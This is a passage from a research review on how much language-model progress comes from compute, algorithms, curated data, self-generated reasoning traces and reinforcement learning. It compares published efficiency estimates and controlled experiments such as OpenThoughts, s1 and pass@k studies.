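The slope *k* measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and *b* measures the quality of the software. The researchers estimated *k* from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained each generation at several sizes with one recipe. The average slope was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6. Using the slope from one generation at a time gives a factor of 5 for the first Llama, 4 for Llama 2 and 20 for Llama 3.1. The researchers could not explain why Llama 3.1 was so different. With statistical error included, the factor ranges from 1 to 50.

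In a 2026 review for Epoch AI, Ho found that published estimates ranged from factors of 1.1 to 300 a year, including their error ranges. His own best guess was 10, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between 2 and 50. He believed the rate was at least several times a year partly because different methods agreed on it. He also compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which took the same amount of training compute and scores far lower on a general-knowledge test. This comparison implies a factor of 2 to 5 a year.

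The 2024 estimate may be too high. It rests on the assumption that all companies have equally good software at any given time, which Ho now calls clearly false. Parker Whitfill, another researcher, calculated that because of this error the true rate could be as low as one-ninth of the estimate.

These rates are all weak evidence about reasoning. The 2024 estimate used text prediction, which RL does not improve. The *Rosetta Stone* estimate used the scores of finished models, so it includes gains from RL, but it lacked good figures for RL compute, which developers rarely publish. Its slope also came from Llama models that predate reasoning models. If a developer uses ten times more compute for RL, the resulting gain therefore raises *b* and counts as software progress, just as a gain from a better learning rule would. The estimate also excluded distilled models, because a teacher's compute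 would distort the relation between a model's score and its own training compute.

Ho found only one yearly rate for post-training alone, a factor of 3 in Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic called it an informal estimate and gave no reasoning for it. Ho's own guess of 10 is meant to include post-training, the part that matters most for reasoning models and has the least data behind it.

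### What the remainder consists of

At a factor of 10 a year, software would have become about a million times more efficient in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho finds it hard to believe that algorithms improved that much, because the two models have fairly similar designs. He thinks better data and larger training runs explain much of the gain.

**Better data.** Beren Millidge believes that data accounts for most of the remainder. He compares Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's later Qwen3, which is far better even though the two have nearly the same design and training set-up. He credits the improvement almost entirely to Qwen3's larger and better-chosen data, much of it synthetic maths and code aimed at the skills that benchmarks test. He also points to spending on human-made training data, noting that Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that sell it, each had revenue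 of about a billion dollars a year. Millidge offers his view as an impression from working in the field, without detailed evidence. He proposed testing it by training old and new recipes on old and new data, which Patel and Han later did for pre-training.

Millidge treats RL as one of the few big algorithmic advances, but says that it depended on data too. RL began to work partly because base models had become good enough to solve some problems unaided, largely because they were trained on better text. Even if he is right, his account does not show how much expert-written answers and model-written text each contributed, because he counts both as data.

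In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes, a researcher who says he is no expert on training language models, divides progress into five kinds: improvements to the core learning algorithm, techniques for handling long documents, engineering for particular hardware, better data, and changes such as RL that he doesn't think can be expressed as efficiency. He guesses that the first kind has brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year, apart from the transformer itself and the correct balance between model size and data.

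His worked example is nanochat, a small model from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, which matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019 and nanochat cost $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests how that factor might break down:

600 = 6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithm) × 2.5 (engineering) × 8 (better data)

Excluding hardware, the gain is a factor of 100. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for 45% of it, the learning algorithm for 35% and engineering for 20%. Byrnes chose these numbers, rather than measuring them, to show that his account is plausible. They also don't carry over to reasoning models, because nanochat was matching a 2019 model on tests that need little reasoning.

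One reader objected to Byrnes's classification of synthetic data, arguing that better synthetic data comes from better algorithms and should count as algorithmic progress. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned entirely from games against itself, and few people would call its success a gain from data. The reader added that human-written RL problems would be useless without RL, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two caused more of the gain. Both points apply to self-generated traces, which would count as data in Byrnes's scheme and as algorithms in the reader's, even though the two agree about what happened during training.

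**Larger training runs.** Gundlach and colleagues give a third explanation, based on their finding that some innovations save more compute in larger training runs. They estimate that algorithms became about 3,360 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Two changes account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. The move from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training text, contributed a factor of 3.7. Everything else they counted contributed a combined factor of 2.6.

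These figures depend on a long extrapolation. The largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ operations, and the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷. The researchers extended the fitted lines to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a typical large run in 2023. An earlier version of the paper extrapolated to about 10²³ operations and estimated a gain of more than 20,000-fold. Small errors in the slopes grow over such a distance. If the efficiency gain is proportional to a power of compute, an error of 0.05 in the exponent changes the result by a factor of 1.8 over five orders of magnitude. When the researchers varied the difference in slopes by 25% in either direction, the same two changes still accounted for most of the gain.

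The paper is less informative about recent models because it stops in 2023, tests no datasets and leaves out RL. Its estimate is also 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 Ho and colleagues found for the same years. The paper lists better data as one possible reason for the gap.

Growing budgets may also distort yearly figures less than they distort a comparison over a decade. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 recipe would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the newer model, so the measured gain is about 3.3. If the company instead trained the 2026 recipe with the 2025 budget, and the old recipe needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match the result, the gain at a fixed budget would be 2.5. The difference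 is small because the budget grew only threefold, whereas it grew enormously between the last leading LSTM and the models of 2023. Davidson is guessing that companies measure progress by the first method, which compares models trained on different budgets.

### Anthropic's statement

Insiders know the compute figures that outsiders have to estimate. In the same December 2026 article, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, although compute remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, made a similar point that day, writing that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train and many took far fewer, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

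This is good evidence that bigger training runs were not the main cause of Anthropic's progress. Its implications for traces depend on whether "algorithmic progress" includes data. If the term means everything except the quantity of compute, as it does in Merali's accounting, it covers human-made problems, expert answers and self-generated traces as well as new methods. Kaplan's statement would then be compatible with Millidge's view that most of the progress comes from data. The term could also have a narrower meaning. *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, describes McCandlish's point as being about more efficient training methods.

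Companies may also count some engineering work as algorithmic progress. Byrnes raises this possibility about a 2025 estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that efficiency improves about fourfold a year. If Anthropic buys more chips, coordinating them might lower the share of their capacity in use from 60% to 40%, and engineers might then restore it to 60%. Someone inside the company could call this a 1.5-fold gain from better algorithms. An outsider who has already counted the extra chips would count the same improvement twice by adding this gain.

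### What public figures can bound

A simple model shows how far outside estimates can go. Let *g* be the logarithm of a reasoning model's compute-equivalent gain, and suppose that four contributions add up to it:

*g* = *m* + *h* + *s* + *t*

Here *m* is the learning method, *h* the human-made problems and checks, *s* the self-generated traces and *t* the longer thinking. This ignores interactions between them, which makes the task look easier than it is.

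Each pair of models that Ho and Berg compared gives a value for *g*, and switching a model's thinking on and off gives a rough value for *t*. If none of the contributions is negative, *s* can be no larger than *g* − *t*. With a tenfold total gain split evenly between *t* and the rest, self-generated traces accounted for at most a factor of about 3.2 in the step to the first reasoning models. With a hundredfold gain, the top of Ho and Berg's range, the limit would be 10. The limit would be lower under Ord's division, and higher if longer thinking were counted as partly a product of training.

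The lower limit is zero because public pairs of models show only the sum of *m*, *h* and *s*. Developers introduced all three in the same release, so an ordinary model has none of them and a reasoning model has them all. The values (0.1, 0.1, 0.3) therefore fit the data as well as (0.3, 0.1, 0.1). A hundred more such pairs would make the sum more precise without separating its parts. Some pairs would also add another unknown, since Ho thinks it's possible that OpenAI trained o3 partly on output from GPT-4.5.

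Yearly rates of software improvement also don't show how much progress came from self-generated traces. If software improves tenfold a year, those traces could account for nearly all of the gain or almost none. Pre-training loss can't serve as a trace-free baseline because developers can put model-written text into pre-training, as DeepSeek did when V3 learned from an earlier R1. Separating the contributions requires training models that differ only in the source of their traces.

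## Experiments that change the training data and keep the method

Few published experiments change only the source of the reasoning traces. Many more keep the training method and change some other part of the data, such as the questions, the filter or the teacher model. These experiments show how much of a gain credited to "data" comes from good human choices.

### Old and new text in pre-training

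Patel and Han's grid of model recipes and text datasets is the cleanest example, although it covers only pre-training. The recipes range from GPT-2's in 2019 to OLMo 2's in 2025. The oldest dataset is OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest is UltraFineWeb, which is far larger and uses much more sophisticated filtering.

For each pairing, Patel and Han looked for the best balance between model size and amount of text. Loss is hard to compare between models trained on different text, so they scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple choice. At the largest compute budget, reaching a given score took 12.0 times less compute with the 2025 text than with the 2019 text, and 3.7 times less with the 2025 recipe than with the 2019 recipe.

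These gains overlap, as the yearly ones did. Multiplied together, they give a 44-fold gain, but the joint gain of 1.57 times a year compounds to only about 15-fold over six years. On a logarithmic scale, data therefore accounts for 92% of the gain if the text improves first and 52% if the recipe does. The finding that separate recipe and text effects explain 88% of the variation in scores comes from 49 models, each trained once at a smaller budget. The two effects on scores can also be additive when the compute savings don't multiply, because each extra point takes more compute as scores level off.

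People wrote nearly all of this text for other people to read, and most of the collections were selected from the same crawl of the web. The gain from data in the grid therefore comes mainly from researchers gathering more pages and filtering them better. Patel and Han tested no synthetic text, so none of the gain comes from models learning from their own output.

They also doubt that the ratio holds for large models. A small model has little capacity, so poor text does it more harm, while a large one can absorb mediocre text and still benefit from the rest. They think newer recipes helped mostly by preventing failures that appear only at scale, which made bigger training runs possible. Runs of 10¹⁹ operations are too small to show that benefit.

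### Choosing questions and a teacher

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran the largest set of controlled comparisons on reasoning traces, with more than 1,000 experiments. For each experiment, they built a set of 31,600 examples, used it for SFT on the same small model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and averaged the model's scores on eight maths, coding and science tests. They changed one step of the data pipeline at a time and kept the best version before moving on to the next step. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the traces, except when they compared teacher models.

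| What they changed | Better option | Worse option | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of code questions | 38.8 (best of 27) | 21.6 (worst) | 17.2 |
| Source of maths questions | 38.1 (best of 21) | 24.4 (worst) | 13.7 |
| Number of code sources mixed | 41.3 (two) | 36.4 (sixteen) | 4.9 |
| Teacher for maths | 44.2 (QwQ-32B) | 41.6 (DeepSeek-R1) | 2.6 |
| Teacher for code | 44.2 (QwQ-32B) | 42.3 (DeepSeek-R1) | 1.9 |

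The question source has the biggest effect partly because the first two rows compare the best option with the worst. The three best code sources were within 1.1 points of one another, so a developer who already had a good source would have gained more by changing the teacher. A third teacher, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, did far worse than the other two, at 30.6 for maths and 29.0 for code.

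Filtering the questions also helped. For code, Guha and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rate each question's difficulty and kept the hardest, which raised the score by 6 points over a random selection. For maths, keeping the questions to which a model gave the longest answers raised the score by 4 points.

Filtering the answers did not help. The researchers generated twice as many answers as they needed and had each filter pick half. On maths, the model trained on a random half scored 41.6, and the model trained on a half checked by a GPT model scored 40.0. RL uses the answer check to separate good attempts from bad ones, but SFT on a strong teacher's traces seems to work without it.

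In science, training on 16 answers to each question worked about as well as training on one answer to each of 16 times as many questions. It also made little difference whether a model or people wrote the questions. The best maths source, which a model had written, led to a score of 58.8 on the maths tests, and a human-written source led to 58.5.

QwQ-32B was the better teacher even though DeepSeek-R1 beat it by 8 points on GPQA Diamond and by 23 on JEEBench, a set of Indian engineering-entrance problems. Alibaba made both QwQ-32B and the student model, so QwQ's traces may have been closer to what the student would have written on its own. Three teachers are too few to confirm this.

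The final set had 1.2 million examples. The model trained on it averaged 55.3 on twelve tests, compared with 24.0 for the model it started from. Machines wrote all of the traces and some of the questions, and rated the difficulty. People listed the candidate sources, chose the tests that determined each winner, and ran a search over 1,000 experiments, which the size of the dataset doesn't reflect. So only part of the 31-point gain can be credited to machine-written text.

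The best choices also don't carry over from one recipe to another. In *OpenMMReasoner* (2025), a recipe for models that reason about images as well as text, filtering examples by difficulty and removing very short ones both lowered scores. The researchers attributed the drop to a loss of variety in the answers and kept all 583,000 examples.

### Sets of a thousand examples

Other groups got strong results from far smaller sets. The s1 set has 1,000 questions picked from a pool of 59,000, with traces from Google's Gemini. A later version, s1.1, uses traces from DeepSeek-R1 that are about twice as long. The LIMO set has only 817 examples, according to *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025). These were chosen by hand and could match much larger sets, according to the summary in *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026).

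Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on s1.1, a dataset small enough for one person to read. The model got 64.4% on the 2024 AIME, ten points below o1's score, which suggests that the volume of training text does not determine the gain.

The usual reply is that such a small set mostly draws out ability the model acquired in pre-training. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), who reviewed more than 150 studies in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, write that a few demonstrations produce strong behaviour only when the skill is already within the base model's reach. On this view, people get credit for choosing the examples, but the skill came from pre-training text that they did not count.

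If so, the same 1,000 examples should help some models much more than others. *Hint Tuning* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) used s1.1 as a baseline on four models that could already reason. The scores below are averages over five maths tests.

| Starting model | Before | After s1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 40.7 | 43.4 | +2.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 48.3 | 51.8 | +3.5 |
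| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 51.6 | 57.2 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 59.3 | 51.4 | −7.9 |

The gain grew with model size, as expected if larger models have more ability for training to draw out. But the three models that gained had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, so s1.1 gave them a little more data from the same teacher. The model that got worse had been the strongest before training on s1.1. Afterward it wrote about 40% fewer tokens per problem, so it may have learned to stop thinking too early. The dataset's effect ranged from −7.9 to +5.6 points, so its contribution can only be stated for a particular model.

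The *OpenThoughts* results fit less well with the idea that a small set of examples is enough. Scores rose steadily as Guha and colleagues went from 316 examples to 31,600, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on their large set outscored the same model trained on s1.1 or LIMO. If training only switched on an existing ability, a thousand examples should have produced most of the gain. The rising scores are compatible with the extra examples teaching the model something new or drawing out more of the ability it already had.

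### What a trace adds to an answer

In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of including reasoning traces in the training data. They gave 1.3 million general prompts to one teacher, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, once with its reasoning mode off and once with it on. They then trained Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes on either the plain answers or the answers with traces. Because the prompts and teacher were the same, the choice of questions can't explain the difference in scores.

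| Model size (parameters) | Open-ended maths, plain answers | Open-ended maths, with traces | General multiple choice, plain answers | General multiple choice, with traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 17.7 | 22.4 | 49.6 | 43.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 24.1 | 43.7 | 65.2 | 65.0 |
| 3 billion | 39.9 | 55.4 | 72.0 | 75.6 |
| 7 billion | 45.0 | 66.3 | 79.1 | 84.2 |
| 14 billion | 53.6 | 74.7 | 82.3 | 90.4 |

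Traces added about 21 points on open-ended maths for the two largest models. They added much less on multiple-choice general-knowledge questions, where they made the smallest model worse.

Training on traces can also damage skills outside the subject they cover. When Boizard and colleagues trained models on 300,000 maths prompts instead, the smallest model scored 31.8 on general open-ended questions after training on plain answers and 8.2 after training on traces. The largest model scored nearly the same either way, at 70.8 and 69.2.

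Some of the 21-point gain comes from extra compute. Traces are 5 to 20 times as long as plain answers, so training on them takes proportionally more compute. At equal training compute, a larger model trained on plain answers generally did at least as well as a smaller one trained on traces. For example, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on plain answers scored about the same on open-ended maths as the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on traces, and took 1.6 times less compute to train. Traces were competitive only on open-ended tasks, and only for models with at least 7 billion parameters. Using traces for only the last quarter of the training examples brought most of the benefit, so developers can avoid much of the extra compute.

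A second experiment removed reasoning from the training data of a web agent, a model that carries out tasks on websites. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), the agent completed 41.5% of its test tasks after training on a teacher's full reasoning and 33.6% after training on the teacher's actions alone. It did worse with truncated reasoning than with none, completing 31.0% when each block of reasoning was cut to 500 characters, about half the average length, and 26.8% when each was cut to 250.

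Where a trace is cut seems to matter. Hwang and colleagues removed about a fifth of the tokens from the middle of traces from DeepSeek-R1 and other models, keeping the beginning and the end. Average scores on three tests rose slightly, from 73.5 to 75.2 for a 32-billion-parameter model and from 65.8 to 67.5 for an 8-billion-parameter model. Keeping only the beginning of each trace lowered the smaller model's score to 62.2, and keeping only the end lowered it to 59.9.

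Hwang and colleagues believe that the model fills in the missing middle from its own knowledge. If so, part of what looks like learning from a teacher's text is ability the student already had, which supports the reply to s1 and LIMO. But the gains are small, between one and two points.

### A model's own traces against a teacher's

The traces discussed so far all came from a teacher. Few experiments directly compare a teacher's traces with the student's own on the same problems and with a single round of SFT. Three experiments from 2026 come closest, and their results conflict.

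The best-controlled experiment is in *Learning What to Imitate* (2026), by researchers at EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Allen Institute for AI. The student was Qwen3-1.7B and the teacher was Qwen3-8B, a larger model from the same family. Each wrote eight attempts at every training problem in MATH. The researchers kept one attempt per problem from each model, choosing a correct one at random if there was any and an incorrect one otherwise. They trained the student on either its own attempts or the teacher's, and repeated everything with three random seeds.

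In the table, the average is the share of 64 attempts that were right, and pass@64 is the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts. Minerva is a set of university-level science and maths problems.

| Test | Average, own traces | Average, teacher traces | Pass@64, own traces | Pass@64, teacher traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 11.1 | 8.7 | 41.7 | 46.7 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 80.9 | 80.0 | 97.1 | 98.2 |
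| MATH500 | 70.6 | 69.4 | 95.3 | 96.0 |
| Minerva | 27.9 | 27.3 | 54.0 | 54.8 |

On all four tests, training on the student's own traces gave a better average score, and training on the teacher's gave a better pass@64. The student's traces made the model more reliable at what it could already do, while the teacher's slightly widened the range of problems it could sometimes solve. That wider range would matter more for later RL, which can strengthen only solutions that the model sometimes finds. But the gaps are small. On AIME, five points of pass@64 is one or two problems out of 30, and the scores varied by about that much between seeds.

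The researchers attribute the lower averages to what they call confident conflicts, where the student predicts one token with near certainty and the teacher's trace contains another. The difference is often a space, a line break or a way of writing a fraction, rather than anything mathematical. SFT still trains the student to produce the teacher's token, which can disturb abilities unrelated to the problem. On a test of following instructions, the student scored 38.8 after training on the teacher's traces and 41.7 after training on its own.

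Their remedy was to generate traces from a blend of the two models. For each token, the better of their two versions combines the probabilities like this:

*p*_mix = (1/*Z*) × *p*_student^(1−*α*) × *p*_teacher^*α*, with *α* = *H*^(1/4)

*H* measures how unsure the student is about the next token, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. If *H* is 0.5, *α* is 0.84 and the teacher has most of the influence on the next token. If *H* is 0.0001, *α* is 0.1 and the student writes mostly what it would have written alone. Training on these traces gave 11.5 on the AIME average and 50.0 on pass@64, better than training on traces from the student alone or the teacher alone. The student and teacher wrote these traces together, so a rule that credits each trace to a single author can't be applied to them.

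Fan and colleagues report a larger advantage for a model's own traces, but their evidence is weaker. They shorten a reasoning model's traces by feeding longer and longer portions of each one to an ordinary model from the same family until that model gets the right answer. They then train the reasoning model on only the portion that was needed. The 1,000 questions came from s1. After training on its own traces, the model scored 50.0% on the 2025 AIME and 53.3% on a set of problems from HMMT, a student maths tournament. After training on traces from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, it scored 43.3% and 26.7%.

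Each test has only 30 problems, so the AIME gap is two problems and the HMMT gap is eight. Another baseline, plain SFT on an outside model's traces, scored 46.6% on AIME and 50.0% on HMMT, almost as well as the model's own traces. Before any of this training, the model had scored 73.3% on AIME and 40.0% on HMMT, so the AIME comparison shows which traces lowered the score less.

Fan and colleagues also found that training on only the 421 traces with correct answers gave lower scores (43.3% and 33.3%) than training on all 1,000. They take this as a sign that a failed attempt can still teach good habits, such as checking intermediate steps. But the smaller set had less than half as many examples, which could explain the lower scores just as well.

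The third experiment supports the opposite conclusion. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, trained Qwen3-8B on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. They also tested it on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a similar set not used in training. Scores are the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference answer.

| Training text | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
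|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 51.6 |
| Correct answers only | 56.2 | 47.9 |
| The model's own correct traces | 42.6 | 52.1 |
| Its own traces after a teacher's edits | 58.4 | 68.6 |

For the last row, the student wrote four attempts at each question. A teacher model then cleaned up the reasoning in the successful attempts and repaired the failed ones, using the verified answer as a guide. The researchers gave the candidates to a frozen copy of the student and kept the version that made it most likely to produce the verified answer.

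Training on the edited traces gave a score 15.8 points higher on MuSiQue than training on the student's unedited ones. This gap doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the traces, because the edited set also covered questions the student had failed, and the training put extra weight on the final answer. The student started at 34%, so it had few successes of its own to learn from, which may be why the teacher's help mattered more here than on MATH.

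In the same table, the contributions of the verified answers and the edited traces vary widely between tests. On MuSiQue, the answers alone accounted for 22.0 of the 24.2 points gained, so the traces seem to matter little there. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the answers alone lowered the score by 3.7 points, and the edited traces raised it by 17.0.

In all three experiments, the sets of the model's own traces still depended on people, who assembled the problems, supplied the answers and set the selection rules, even where another model applied those rules. Li, Zhao and colleagues argue more generally that when a model writes its own training text, human curation remains but moves to whatever determines which attempts count, such as an answer key, a program that runs code or a majority vote. In the MATH and *Hint Tuning* experiments, both versions used the same problems, so the difference between their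 results doesn't measure what those problems contributed to both. In the MuSiQue experiment, the edited set covered more questions than the student's own set, so part of the difference may come from the extra questions and their answers.

These students were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and each had a larger or stronger model to learn from. The developer of the strongest model has no stronger teacher, and has to choose between the model's own traces and human-written traces. None of the three experiments tested human-written traces.

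## Experiments on what reinforcement learning adds

RL trains a model on its own attempts, so it needs no stronger teacher. If RL teaches the model to solve problems it could never solve before, the new ability came from those attempts. If RL only makes the model produce its good solutions more often, the ability came from pre-training, and much of the credit belongs to the people who wrote the pre-training text.

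### Counting the attempts a model needs

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by measuring pass@k for anything from one to several hundred attempts per problem. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, then:

chance of at least one success in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. Its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@256 is 99%. RL then raises the success rate on the first problem to 90% and lowers it to zero on the second. Pass@1 rises to 45%, but pass@256 falls to 50% because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

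Yue and colleagues found curves that cross in this way. They compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with versions trained with RL on school maths problems, without SFT. On six maths tests, the RL models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva's university-level problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL version within 128 attempts. Two other RL models started nearly 30% ahead of their base models on AIME problems and still fell behind as attempts increased. The pattern was the same on programming and image-based problems.

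A model with hundreds of tries might guess the right answer to a maths problem, so the researchers read the reasoning on the hardest solved problems. In GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL model had one for 23 of 25. Guessing matters even less in programming, where an attempt has to pass a set of tests.

They also checked how probable the RL model's answers were under the base model. On two AIME problems, the base model gave them about the same probability as its own most likely answers. In a separate training run, RL on the model's own attempts raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered pass@256, so it narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. SFT on traces from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, widened that range, and the trained model beat its base model at every number of attempts.

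*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a later experiment that is consistent with this. A small Qwen maths model got 29 GSM8K problems wrong before RL and right afterwards. The pre-RL model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. These are easy problems, though, and much of the gain from short RL runs came from better formatting. Longer training added a modest gain in reasoning.

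Selection can still improve a model substantially. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, the RL models' pass@1 remained more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. If that pass@256 were a ceiling, RL could add more than 40 points by making rare successes reliable. But a trace loop that only selected solutions would stall at the ceiling until better pre-training or new data raised it.

### Whether pass@k shows a ceiling

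Pass@256 only approximates everything a model could do. With enough attempts, even random typing would produce a correct proof, so the claim that a base model could already solve a problem is meaningful only for a stated number of attempts.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found a different weakness in the argument. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and no SFT, then built a hybrid of the base model and the RL model. When the two models' most likely next tokens differ, which happens at about 4% of positions, the hybrid uses the RL model's token. Otherwise it samples from the base model. The table gives pass@k, in percent, on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025.

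| Attempts per problem | Base model | RL model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 19.0 |
| 16 | 31.0 | 39.4 | 41.7 |
| 64 | 43.3 | 51.9 | 54.7 |
| 128 | 52.5 | 57.1 | 61.0 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 67.5 |

The first two columns of scores reproduce Yue and colleagues' result, since the RL model's lead disappears at 256 attempts. But the hybrid beat the RL model by 6 points at 256 attempts and nearly matched it on one attempt. RL had taught the model useful choices but also made its answers less varied. Among 16 attempts at a problem, the base model began in 15.6 different ways on average, the RL model in 3.2 and the hybrid in 9.7. This loss of variety may be why the RL model's curve flattens, although Zhang, Lu and colleagues did not establish this.

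They also don't claim that RL created solutions the base model could not reach. The hybrid's 6-point lead over the base model at 256 attempts is just within the range of chance, and the hybrid runs two models at every step.

Other replies concern how developers run RL. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that researchers on the 2025 ProRL project argue that earlier tests covered too few kinds of problem and stopped training too soon. They also argue that longer RL training on unfamiliar tasks can extend a model's range.

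*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) addresses a limit of GRPO, which learns nothing from problems on which every attempt fails. The researchers used many samples to find problems just beyond the model's ability, then gave it a little help from a teacher on them. Once some attempts succeeded, ordinary RL could reinforce them. Pass@256 improved more consistently than with ordinary RL alone. But the new reasoning came from the teacher, so the result doesn't show that a model can expand the range of problems it can solve without help.

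### How little text RL has to change

The hybrid's results also show where the gain from RL comes from. In the main run of 16 attempts per problem, RL raised the average AIME score from 10.0% to 19.3%. The hybrid reached 18.4%, achieving 90.5% of that gain.

The RL model nearly always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same raised its score to 13.2%, which accounted for 35% of the gain. The RL model's other choices were harder to imitate. It often used the word "Wait", but when Zhang, Lu and colleagues forced the base model to write "Wait" at positions picked by a fixed rule, its score dropped to 4.5%. In 38 successful hybrid answers, three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and less than 3% were openings or words of hesitation.

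The researchers also tried power sampling, which makes a model give its most likely answers even more often. This recovered about 18% of RL's gain on MATH-500 and brought no consistent improvement on AIME, a harder test, so RL does more than increase the probability of answers the base model was already likely to give.

The share of tokens replaced, 4%, doesn't measure how much they contributed, because each one changes everything the base model writes after it. The hybrid's answers were also nearly twice as long as the base model's. The base model wrote the other 96% of the tokens, but on its own it solved only 10% of the problems.

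Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, changed a base model's internal activity rather than its text. They grouped the sentences in a reasoning model's traces into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result or backtracking. For each kind they trained a steering vector, a set of numbers that, when added to the base model's internal activity, makes that kind of step more likely. As the base model wrote its answer, the reasoning model's internal activity determined which vector to add wherever the two models' next tokens would have differed.

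Steering recovered about 76% of the gap in maths scores between base and reasoning models for four models trained by RL, but 11% for four trained by SFT on DeepSeek-R1's traces. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mostly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, whereas SFT on a teacher's traces gives it new ones.

The reasoning model chose when to steer, and the researchers had trained the vectors to make the base model predict the reasoning model's tokens, so the 76% does not show that the base model could have done this alone. The low figure for SFT could also mean that the method suits some models better than others, although the difference remained when the researchers compared models of the same size. Steering recovered only about 20% for QwQ-32B, which went through SFT on reasoning examples and then RL. Published recipes often combine SFT and RL, so a finding about RL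 alone may not describe them well.

### Rewards that carry no information

If RL mostly selects abilities a model already has, a poor reward might be enough to bring them out. In 2025 Shao and colleagues tested the extreme case by rewarding attempts at random. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Taken at face value, this means nearly three-quarters of the gain did not depend on checking answers.

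The result did not generalize well. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen model's gains mostly disappeared on the 2025 AIME, whose problems were newer than the model.

One explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a clean set of problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. If this explanation is right, RL helped the model recall answers from its training text. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) partly rebuts this by noting that none of its RL data appears among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. However, that concerns the RL problems, not the test problems, and the same paper notes that Qwen's developers acknowledged possible contamination because MATH's training and test problems are very similar.

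Shao and colleagues suspected instead that clipping, GRPO's limit on each update, favours whatever the model already tends to write. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in the style of computer code, which happens to work well. Other researchers replied that this effect is too small to explain the result. They pointed to the model's strength, since most of a strong model's attempts are right and random rewards therefore rarely reinforce a mistake.

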